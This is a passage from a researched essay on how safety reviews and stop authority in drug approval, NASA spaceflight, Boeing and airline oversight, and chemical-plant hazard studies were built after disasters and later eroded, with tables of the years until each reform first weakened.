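A drug usually goes through three phases of human trials. In Phase 1, researchers test its safety and dosage in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. In Phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In Phase 3, they test it on hundreds or thousands. Before the first US trial, the company must send its animal data to the FDA and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial.

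Between trial phases, managers decide whether to continue, and the approval requirement gives them a financial reason to stop when a drug does poorly. Suppose an approved drug would earn a company $1 billion, and Phase 3 costs $100 million. If poor Phase 2 results cut the chance of approval to 5%, going ahead would earn only $50 million on average, less than the trial costs, so the company drops the drug. If it could sell the drug without approval, it could skip Phase 3 and start earning money immediately.

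This gives companies a strong reason to look for problems that would lead the FDA to refuse approval, but much less reason to look for harms too rare or too slow to appear in a trial.

Large trials often have another safeguard, an independent data monitoring board made up of a few outside doctors and statisticians. Patients, their doctors and the company usually don't know who is getting the drug, so nobody running the trial can see deaths accumulating in one group. The board looks at each group's results while the trial is under way and can recommend that the company continue, change or stop it.

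In December 2006, the safety board monitoring Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, found 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. The trial had about 15,000 patients. If the drug had no effect on deaths, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, but it ended the trial and abandoned the drug within a day of hearing from the board.

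The board didn't have stop authority because it could only make recommendations. Companies usually follow such recommendations because they would otherwise have to justify ignoring them to regulators, ethics committees and perhaps juries. Pfizer also had little hope of getting approval for a drug that seemed to kill patients. Its decision shows that a firm will give up a very valuable product before launch, at least when an outsider has the evidence and a regulator controls the market.

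### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller designed to be gentler on the stomach, after the FDA approved it in May 1999. In a trial published the next year, patients on Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The label did not carry a heart warning until April 2002, because the FDA had to negotiate the wording with Merck.

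Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. This trial compared it with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference. Each group had roughly 1,300 patients, and 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. The trial's safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004. About 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

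Merck had several years of warning about Vioxx. The drug brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003, and in 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, which is about two years of sales at the 2003 rate. A settlement of that size, years later, is only a modest reason for a company to withdraw a successful drug early.

The scandal drew attention to the FDA's own weaknesses. The agency commissioned a review from the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health. The institute's report, *A Culture of Safety* (2007), describes tension between the staff who reviewed new drugs and the staff who tracked them after approval. The institute also criticised managers for paying too little attention to scientific disagreement, and concluded that the FDA's drug centre was "in urgent need of great change."

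In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require safety studies after approval, order label changes and demand plans for managing a drug's risks. Because these powers apply mostly after release, they made the FDA better at catching a drug like Vioxx once it was on sale, but did little to help keep one off the market. They also depend on the FDA keeping track of safety issues and post-approval studies. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA's data on both were incomplete, outdated and inaccurate.

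### The first people to take a drug

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men at a London hospital became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody made by the German company TeGenero. Staff gave it to them about ten minutes apart. Within hours, all six had a massive immune reaction, and their organs began to fail. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. The dose was 1/500 of a dose that had seemed safe in monkeys, and a regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial.

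TeGenero went bankrupt within months, leaving other companies to learn from its mistake. A British expert group recommended leaving enough time between volunteers to see how each one reacts. If the London staff had waited a day after the first volunteer, only one man would have been hurt. The group also wanted companies to base the first dose of a high-risk drug on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, not only on the largest amount that animals tolerate. European regulators adopted similar guidance in 2007.

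Nine years later, a volunteer died in Rennes, France, in a trial of a drug from the Portuguese company Bial. Earlier volunteers had taken single doses and smaller repeated doses without serious harm. On 10 January 2016 a man in the group taking the highest repeated dose went to hospital. Staff gave the other five men their next dose the following morning. The first man died a week later, and four of the others had neurological symptoms.

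Rennes isn't a clear case of erosion, because regulators had not relaxed the 2007 guidance. That guidance concentrated on the first dose, and the harm came from repeated doses. But continuing to dose volunteers while one man was in hospital, without first finding out why, was a failure of stop authority. European regulators revised the guidance in 2017 to cover repeated doses and to ask for stopping rules written in advance.

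### Tylenol

In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after somebody put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary McNeil. The company recalled about 31 million bottles, which cost it around $100 million, and brought Tylenol back in packaging with three seals. The FDA soon required tamper-resistant packaging for most non-prescription medicines. In 1986 a woman in New York state died from another poisoned capsule, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling its non-prescription medicines in capsules that people could open.

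Business schools still teach Johnson & Johnson's 1982 Tylenol recall as a model. The recall shows that the company would pay a lot to protect its customers after a disaster, but it shows little about how the company reviewed products before release, because the poisoner tampered with the bottles after they had left the factory.

In 2009 and 2010 the company faced a different problem, poor quality control at its factories. The FDA said McNeil had known since 2008 that some of its products had a musty smell, but had not investigated properly or told the agency promptly. In 2009 McNeil also sent contractors into shops to buy up faulty packets of Motrin, another painkiller, without announcing a recall. In April 2010 it recalled more than 136 million bottles of children's medicine, some of which might have contained tiny metal particles or too much of the active ingredient. McNeil pleaded guilty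 in 2015 to a criminal charge over the metal particles and paid $25 million.

In 1982 Johnson & Johnson warned the whole country, but 27 years later its subsidiary McNeil tried to retrieve a faulty product in secret. If 15% of staff had left each year, only about 1% of the 1982 workforce would still have been there. McNeil had a legal duty to check every batch before release throughout this period, so such a duty doesn't guarantee that a company will do the checks well.

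### Industry fees and faster approval

By the late 1980s, patients with AIDS were dying while they waited for drugs, and the FDA came under pressure to move faster. In 1992 it created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, and confirm the benefit later. This lowered the standard of evidence, but a patient who will probably die without treatment can sensibly accept more uncertainty.

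That same year Congress let the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs, in return for meeting deadlines. By the mid-2000s the fees paid for about half of the drug centre's work. They made reviews faster and more predictable, but the Institute of Medicine found that they also put reviewers under intense pressure. In a government survey published in 2003, 40% of the centre's staff with at least five years at the agency said the process had made thorough scientific reviews harder to do.

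It is hard to tell whether the fees led the FDA to approve more dangerous drugs. Companies later withdrew 4.4% of new drugs from 1985–1988, less than 2% of those from 1993–1996, and 5.3% of those from 1997–2000. But there were only 15 withdrawals in all 16 years, so a few drugs could account for the changes. Another study of 20 withdrawals found no link between withdrawal and the speed of approval.

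Congress tends to investigate the FDA for approving a bad drug, and rarely for keeping a good one off the market. That gives FDA officials a reason to be careful even when no disaster is in the news.

### From two trials to one

The FDA long expected companies to show that a drug worked in two major trials. A 1997 law allowed it to accept one trial plus other confirming evidence. In February 2026 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one trial plus confirming evidence would become the normal requirement (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*).

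They acknowledge that a second trial protects against an ineffective drug passing by luck. Such a drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, but only about a 0.06% chance of passing two. But they argue that scientists now understand how drugs work well enough to make a second trial unnecessary in most cases, and that one well-designed trial is better than two poor ones.

The risk depends on how many of the drugs that reach final trials actually work. Suppose 1,000 drugs get that far, and a trial correctly detects 90% of those that work:

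| Drugs that work | Pass one trial | Useless drugs among them | Pass two trials | Useless drugs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 20 (10%) | About 162 | Fewer than 1 |
| 600 | 550 | 10 (2%) | About 486 | Fewer than 1 |

A second trial screens out nearly all the useless drugs, but also some good ones. If most drugs that reach this stage work, and the confirming evidence is strong, one trial may be enough.

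Fewer trials also make rare harms easier to miss, because they usually mean fewer patients. If a drug seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has a 63% chance of including at least one person who is harmed. With two such trials, the chance rises to 86%.

The change is smaller than it sounds, because Makary and Prasad were mostly turning a common exception into the rule. More than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market with one major trial, according to BioPharma Dive. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the number of studies behind each approval had declined since 2016, and that one had been the most common number since 2017.

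A better understanding of biology is a legitimate reason to ask for less evidence, and cancer specialists have relied on single trials for years. But Makary and Prasad support their case with one very successful leukaemia drug and don't compare how one-trial and two-trial drugs turned out. They also cite lower costs and faster launches, which are not evidence of safety. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The change looks justified for drugs whose biology scientists understand well, but making it the default for all drugs looks at least partly like an erosion of safety review.

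The FDA issued draft guidance along these lines in June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) says the draft changes how the FDA plans to apply the legal standard, but not the standard itself. The law firm thinks the draft could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial.

### Whether approval has lasted because it is law

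After layoffs and early retirements in 2025, the FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). FDA Commissioner Makary resigned in May 2026, and in November the White House withdrew its nominee to succeed him. The agency is now on its second acting commissioner since Makary left (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

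In June 2025 Makary had also announced vouchers that would cut some reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called that timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Critics also worried that the FDA would favour companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by cutting prices. The agency awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs. It has awarded none since Makary left, according to McGovern (2026) in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the programme, but the health department denies this.

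Throughout this period, companies still needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug. Only Congress can repeal that requirement, whereas the vouchers depended on one commissioner and stalled within a year. The study of 146 drug companies found that their extra caution after a serious error faded, but the requirement applies regardless of how cautious a company is.

Yet the law protected the FDA's power to refuse to approve a drug better than it protected the standard of evidence the agency applied. The expectation of two trials was largely the FDA's own practice, so a commissioner could change it without asking Congress.

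Drug approval may have lasted partly because drug companies benefit from it, as well as because the law requires it. Doctors and insurers trust approved drugs, and the cost of trials keeps out weaker competitors. Without these benefits, the industry might have fought harder to abolish approval.

The table lists the first documented weakening or failure of each reform, counting gaps in coverage as failures. For the 1902 act, the first was the Cutter incident of 1955, when two batches of polio vaccine from a licensed company contained live virus and more than 260 people caught polio.

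| Trigger | Gate or reform | First documented weakening or failure | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated antitoxin, 1901 | Licences and inspections for biological products, 1902 | Cutter polio vaccine, 1955 | 53 |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | FDA safety review before sale, 1938 | Thalidomide samples given out without approval, by 1960 | About 22 |
| Thalidomide abroad and a near miss in the US | Explicit approval and proof that a drug works, 1962 | Accelerated approval on less evidence, 1992 (arguably justified) | 30 |
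| Vioxx, withdrawn in 2004 | Power to require studies and label changes after approval, 2007 | Unreliable FDA tracking data, 2015 | 8 |
| TGN1412, 2006 | European guidance on first trials in people, 2007 | Death in Rennes, 2016 | 9 |
| Tylenol poisonings, 1982 | Tamper-resistant packaging, 1982 | Another poisoning, 1986 | 4 |

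## Spacecraft and airliners

NASA rebuilt its safety organisation after each of three fatal accidents, in 1967, 1986 and 2003. Public inquiries followed each accident, and the later ones found when the earlier reforms had weakened. Boeing went through a similar cycle after two crashes of its 737 MAX. Airlines have done better by collecting reports of minor events and fixing their causes, although they too started doing this after fatal accidents.

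### Apollo 1

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in their capsule during a countdown rehearsal on the launch pad. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* describes a capsule full of pure oxygen and flammable material, with an inner hatch that the crew could not open against the pressure. Neither NASA nor its contractor had classed the test as hazardous, so no fire or medical teams were standing by.

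NASA had a simple list of matters to settle before this test could start, but nobody completed or signed it, and staff agreed orally to go ahead. The capsule had also arrived with 113 significant engineering changes still to make.

The board asked for less flammable material, a faster way out, fire tests in full-scale mock-ups and constant monitoring of test safety. According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *NASA Response to Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* (1968), NASA set up an Office of Flight Safety independent of the office that ran the flights, and promised that no crew would fly until the astronauts were completely satisfied with the spacecraft. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to give NASA outside advice. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) notes that NASA's new safety offices got their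 money from the programmes they were supposed to check.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) later described how this system declined. A panel on the safety of shuttle crews met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 and had effectively ceased to exist by 1980. In 1982, after four test flights, NASA declared the shuttle "operational", and several safety offices then lost staff or functions, apparently because managers expected routine flights to need less checking. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring project managers to report most safety problems to the manager of the whole shuttle programme.

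By 1986 the chief engineer at NASA headquarters, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. The Rogers Commission found that one of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

Four successful test flights were poor grounds for these cuts. A vehicle with a 1 in 50 chance of destruction on each flight would survive four flights 92% of the time.

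### How the flight readiness review worked

NASA used the flight readiness review to decide whether a shuttle could launch. Contractors first certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers at NASA's centres reviewed those certificates and passed their own endorsements to the programme manager in Houston. About two weeks before launch, the head of space flight at headquarters chaired a final review. A management team took over for the last 48 hours and met the day before launch to deal with any open issues.

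Senior managers could act only on what their subordinates told them. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each of the shuttle's two booster rockets. From December 1982, NASA listed these joints as parts that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if they failed. The O-rings caused trouble on one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth.

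In 1985, after hot gas had badly damaged an O-ring in a similar joint, NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, a formal safety reason not to launch. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither the programme manager nor the head of space flight knew about the constraint, although NASA's rules required project offices to report such constraints to the programme manager. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the O-ring problem, but the commission found no mention of it in the several inches of readiness paperwork for Challenger's last flight.

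The launch constraint let Mulloy stop a launch, but he could also waive it himself without telling anyone above him. His waivers are a clear case of the normalization of deviance.

### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at Challenger's launch the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold O-rings would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, compared using a stiff O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest earlier launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and a lot of hot gas had got past them. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

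Mulloy rejected the reasoning. Another NASA manager, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly was asked to put numbers on his concern and said he couldn't.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Then a senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. Mason later described the discussion as rational and cited tests in which O-rings had sealed even with large pieces cut out of them. Boisjoly said no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

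Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

At a normal readiness review, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready. That night, Boisjoly testified, the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund said he realised only several days later that the roles had switched.

The switch decided the outcome because nobody had data from a launch that cold. Thiokol could not prove that the seals would work or that they would fail, so whichever side had to prove its case was bound to lose. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that all the seals would fail, since five held.

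NASA had not changed any rule to bring this about. None of its safety staff were on the call, because nobody had thought to invite them. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects at NASA's Marshall centre, discussed Thiokol's concerns with the centre's director that evening but decided not to take them to the programme manager in Houston. The commission concluded that the people who approved the launch would very probably have decided against it if they had known all the facts.

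### What NASA built after Challenger

The Rogers Commission recommended a new joint and a safety office at headquarters. The office was to have "direct authority" over safety throughout NASA, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA redesigned the joint and did not fly the shuttle again for 32 months. It created the office in July 1986 and moved shuttle management from Houston to headquarters.

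But the new office never got direct authority. Each centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. In 1990 Congress's auditors found that most of the funding for these staff still came from the activities they oversaw. The reform had this defect from the start, so it doesn't count as erosion.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board dates the first retreat to early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed. NASA set a goal of cutting the shuttle's budget by 3–5% a year for five years, partly because of a perception that it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission. The cuts went much further under Daniel Goldin, who became NASA's head in 1992. The shuttle's workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002.

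In 1996 NASA moved management of the shuttle back to Houston. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, argued that this restored the flawed structure from before Challenger, and resigned when Goldin went ahead. That year NASA also handed many inspections to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The contractor had to meet safety targets before it could earn performance fees, but it also kept 35% of any money it saved. NASA cut its own compulsory inspections by more than half.

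NASA had evidence for some of these changes. An outside review in 1994 found that the early savings came mainly from greater efficiency, and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel concluded in 1996 that the new contract had not created unacceptable risks. So the cuts of 1991–94 may have been reasonable. The return of management to Houston is harder to defend, because no evidence suggested that the danger that had led NASA to move it out of Houston had gone away.

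A 1995 report for NASA called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system". Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had estimated in 1989 that each flight had a 97–99% chance of success. At 98%, NASA would have an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights. NASA flew 87 missions safely between the two disasters, but this was weak evidence that the estimate was too pessimistic. At 99%, the top of the estimated range, the shuttle would have a 42% chance of 87 safe flights in a row.

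In 2002 another group of advisers suggested that NASA create an independent safety office to hold one of three "keys" needed for every launch. NASA had no such office when Columbia took off in January 2003.

### Columbia and the independent engineers

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and made a hole in its left wing. On 1 February 2003, hot gas entered the hole as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing. Managers refused because the engineers hadn't proved they needed them, even though there was no other way to find out how bad the damage was.

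The board made 29 recommendations, and NASA had to carry out 15 of them before flying again, according to Warwick, a journalist at FlightGlobal. The board doubted that "renewed post-accident vigilance" could keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. It therefore wanted an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and decide on waivers, so that the shuttle's managers could no longer set their own safety margins.

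The board's models included the Navy's submarine programme and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and certifies in a formal letter that each is ready for launch. The Air Force's launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The commercial launches used different rockets, so the checks probably explain only part of the gap.

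NASA set up an independent technical authority in 2005 and soon replaced it with the parallel engineering and safety chains it still uses. It resumed flights in July 2005. BTW Media reports that an outside group judged that NASA had met the intent of only 12 of the 15 conditions, and that the first flight's tank shed another large piece of foam.

The next launch tested the new system. O'Connor had returned to NASA in 2002 and was now its head of safety. In June 2006 he and the agency's chief engineer both recorded a "no-go" because of the remaining foam risk. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Neither objector appealed, and the flight was safe. Unlike the objections of Thiokol's engineers in 1986, theirs reached the person making the decision, but they still couldn't stop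 the launch.

The shuttle made 22 more flights without another loss before it retired in 2011. If the risk of loss were 1 in 50 per flight, 22 flights in a row would still be safe 64% of the time, so the record is weak evidence that the reforms worked.

In June 2024 NASA launched two astronauts in Starliner, a capsule built by Boeing. Several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the space station, and it temporarily lost full control of its movement. NASA admitted in February 2026 that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. In SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), the agency's head, Jared Isaacman, says NASA's hands-off approach to the contract left it without the knowledge to certify the capsule confidently. The Columbia board had criticised NASA for making a similar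 change in the 1990s, when it moved from inspecting contractors' work to reviewing their reports.

NASA refused to bring the astronauts home in Starliner. The capsule returned empty, and the astronauts came back months later in a SpaceX capsule. Having a second company made that refusal much easier, although NASA had also been encouraged to launch Starliner because it wanted two companies.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

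A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases one faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The FAA certifies new aircraft designs, but it lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the work on its behalf. These employees depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion. A House committee investigation later reported that 39% of respondents to an internal Boeing survey in 2016 said they felt undue pressure.

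After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond and let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded the MAX, which stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

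Boeing's board created a committee on aerospace safety in August 2019. The next month Boeing announced a new safety organisation to examine employees' concerns and oversee the staff who act for the FAA. Boeing's engineers would also report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of each business, who had schedules and budgets to meet.

In December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA a say in which of a manufacturer's employees could act on its behalf, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. The law required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems like MCAS. It also barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless they had modern systems for alerting pilots to problems. Two versions of the MAX missed that deadline, and Congress exempted them in return for extra safeguards on the whole MAX fleet. The exemption was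 arguably justified, because similar cockpits make it easier for pilots to switch between versions, but Congress had relaxed its own rule after only two years.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the seats next to the hole were empty. The four bolts that should have held the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel so that a supplier could repair some rivets. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts.

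Boeing's 2019 reforms mainly concerned design, and the missing bolts were a production failure, so the blowout doesn't prove that Boeing had let the reforms erode. But in February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had ordered in the 2020 law reported that the reforms had not fully taken hold even in engineering. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. Many employees did not understand Boeing's new safety procedures, and some doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had made it harder for managers to punish the employees who act for the FAA, but managers could still affect those employees' pay and risk of being laid off.

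The experts started work in 2023, before the blowout, so their findings are better evidence of a general problem than those of an accident inquiry would be.

After the blowout, the FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 planes a month. It has since eased that limit, and Boeing is now trying to hold production steady at 47 a month (Airways Magazine, *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*). In July 2026, after an eight-month review, the FAA restored Boeing's authority to issue the certificates that each new MAX and 787 needs before delivery (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). It approved the largest version of the MAX in October, which triggered the extra safeguards across the fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Boeing's new production line must still pass an FAA audit before it can deliver planes (Johnsson and Ostrower,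 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

The FAA has at least relaxed its controls in steps and after examining Boeing's factories. But Boeing is again certifying its own planes while it tries to build them faster. It also has no independent monitor. Prosecutors agreed to let it hire a compliance consultant instead, and a judge then dismissed the criminal case over the MAX in November 2025.

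### How airlines learn from minor events

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no system for warning other airlines.

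The FAA started a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA can't punish pilots, and it removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Analysts read the reports and send alerts about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them, such as an airport with confusing signs.

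The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) began in the late 1990s, after two crashes in 1996. A fire brought down a ValuJet plane in Florida, killing 110 people, and a fuel-tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 off New York, killing 230. A White House commission then called for cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years.

CAST brings together airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies. Its experts first studied past crashes to find the most common causes, such as flying a working plane into the ground. They then ranked possible fixes by cost and by how much risk each would remove, and members agreed to adopt the best ones. Later, airlines also began pooling data from routine flights. If crews from several airlines get ground-proximity warnings on the same approach, for example, the approach itself is probably the problem, and the FAA can redesign it before anyone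 crashes.

CAST says the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. From February 2009 to January 2025, US passenger airlines had no major fatal crash, although two accidents killed one passenger each. This 16-year gap is much stronger evidence of improved safety than a long gap between rare disasters would be, because US airlines had more than one major fatal crash a year in the 1990s. Even if the rate had since fallen to one every two years, the chance of a 16-year gap would be e^(−16/2), or about 1 in 3,000.

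Flying became much safer, but not only because of CAST. Engines, cockpit warning systems and pilot training improved over the same period, and flying also became safer in other countries.

The long gap ended on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come extremely close there 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024, about once every two weeks. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

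The reporting scheme and CAST can't block a release or ground a plane, but they have led to many fixes for problems that had not yet killed anyone. This shows that not every improvement needs its own disaster. However, both systems came after crashes, so they don't show that an industry will build one without a disaster.

The table gives the number of years from each reform to its first documented weakening or failure. For the two airline systems, that is the failure to act on the near misses at Reagan National, which became public in 2025. Any earlier lapses that nobody investigated would shorten those two intervals.

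| Trigger | Gate or reform | First documented weakening or failure | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1, 1967 | Separate safety offices and an outside advisory panel, 1967 | Crew safety panel lapsed, 1980 | 13 |
| Challenger, 1986 | Headquarters safety office and control of the shuttle, 1986 | Cost-cutting goal, 1991 (clearer erosion in 1996) | 5 |
| Columbia, 2003 | Independent technical authority, 2005 | Starliner launch, 2024 | 19 |
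| 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | Boeing's safety organisation and board committee, 2019 | Door-panel blowout, 2024 | 4 |
| 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | Certification law, 2020 | Exemption for two MAX versions, 2022 (arguably justified) | 2 |
| TWA Flight 514, 1974 | Confidential incident reporting, 1976 | Unheeded near misses at Reagan National, revealed in 2025 | 49 |
| ValuJet and TWA 800 crashes, 1996 | CAST, about 1998 | Unheeded near misses at Reagan National, revealed in 2025 | About 27 |

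## Chemical plants and refineries

The British company ICI invented the chemical industry's best-known safety review in 1964, apparently because its large new plants were hard to get running. Most other companies adopted it only after disasters at Flixborough in England and Bhopal in India. US law began to require such reviews in 1992, after dozens of workers died in explosions at American plants.

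### Reviews of designs, changes and start-ups

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) checks a plant's design before construction. A team goes through the drawings one section at a time and combines a property, such as flow or pressure, with a guideword, such as "no", "more" or "reverse". For a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor, "no flow" leads the team to ask what could stop the water, how hot the reactor would get and whether anyone would notice in time. If the safeguards look weak, the team records what has to change and who must change it.

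Management of change is a review of alterations to an existing plant. Before staff fit a different kind of valve or raise an operating temperature, they must write down the reason and the effects on safety, and get approval. The 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough showed the need for this review. Its operators had removed a faulty reactor and, according to HSE, installed a bypass pipe between two others so that production could continue. Nobody had properly checked whether the pipe could take the strain. It ruptured on 1 June, and the explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room.

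The pre-startup safety review is the closest of these to a release gate. Under US rules, a firm must carry out this review before it lets dangerous chemicals into a new plant. The checks are much the same as those an offshore operator makes before starting up a platform. The firm chooses who carries out the review, and no government inspector has to approve the start-up.

### Why ICI began studying hazards

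The first hazard study was of a plant to make phenol, an industrial chemical. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, production manager Ken Gee borrowed critical examination, a technique ICI used to question management decisions. C&I's *Safety first* (2016) says that three people met three days a week for four months. In only about 150 person-days, they found many hazards and operating problems that ICI would otherwise have missed.

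*HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) gives a commercial reason for the method. In the early 1960s ICI was building much larger plants and struggling to run them. One took about three years to reach full capacity. ICI abandoned another in 1967 or 1968, within six months of starting it up. That closure came too late to explain the phenol study, but it may help explain why ICI had developed the full method by 1968.

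ICI's fatal fires in 1965, 1966 and 1967 came after the phenol study, and none of the three accounts names an accident as the reason for the study. Managers may still have been thinking about deaths, because Kletz writes in *Safety Newsletter Introduction* that ICI's fatal accident rate had been getting worse for ten years before 1968.

The first hazard study is a good example of a strict review that a competing firm invented without a disaster. The spread of hazard studies within ICI is a weaker example, because it followed five deaths in three years at one site. After those deaths, Gee persuaded the board to appoint a technical safety adviser. Trevor Kletz got the job and promoted hazard studies enthusiastically.

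Even a firm that expected no disaster could have good reason to do the study, because it might pay for itself. A team that looks for ways a plant could explode also finds reasons it might not run, and start-up problems are far more common than explosions.

Between 1968 and 1982, ICI's deaths per 100 million working hours (roughly a year's work for 50,000 people) fell from 7 to 2.5. Deaths from process accidents, such as fires and leaks, fell from 4 to almost none, while other deaths fell only from 3 to about 2.5. A general improvement in working conditions would probably have reduced both, so ICI's work on process hazards seems to have helped. But the comparison starts after several unusually bad years, which exaggerates the fall.

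Other companies were slower. ICI's staff first taught the method to outsiders in 1974, and the course filled up shortly after Flixborough. ICI also let Kletz send newsletters about its accidents all over the world, partly because this encouraged competitors to spend as much on safety as ICI did. Kletz retired in 1982, and the newsletters ended 18 months later, when his successor retired too.

Hazard studies have lasted much longer than the newsletters, but firms have not always done them well. Crawley writes that in the 1980s some firms came to see the study as something they had to hold but didn't have to finish, and failed to record whether anyone had acted on it. Many study leaders had no training. Some teams applied every guideword to every property, even where the combination made no sense.

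### From Bhopal to binding rules

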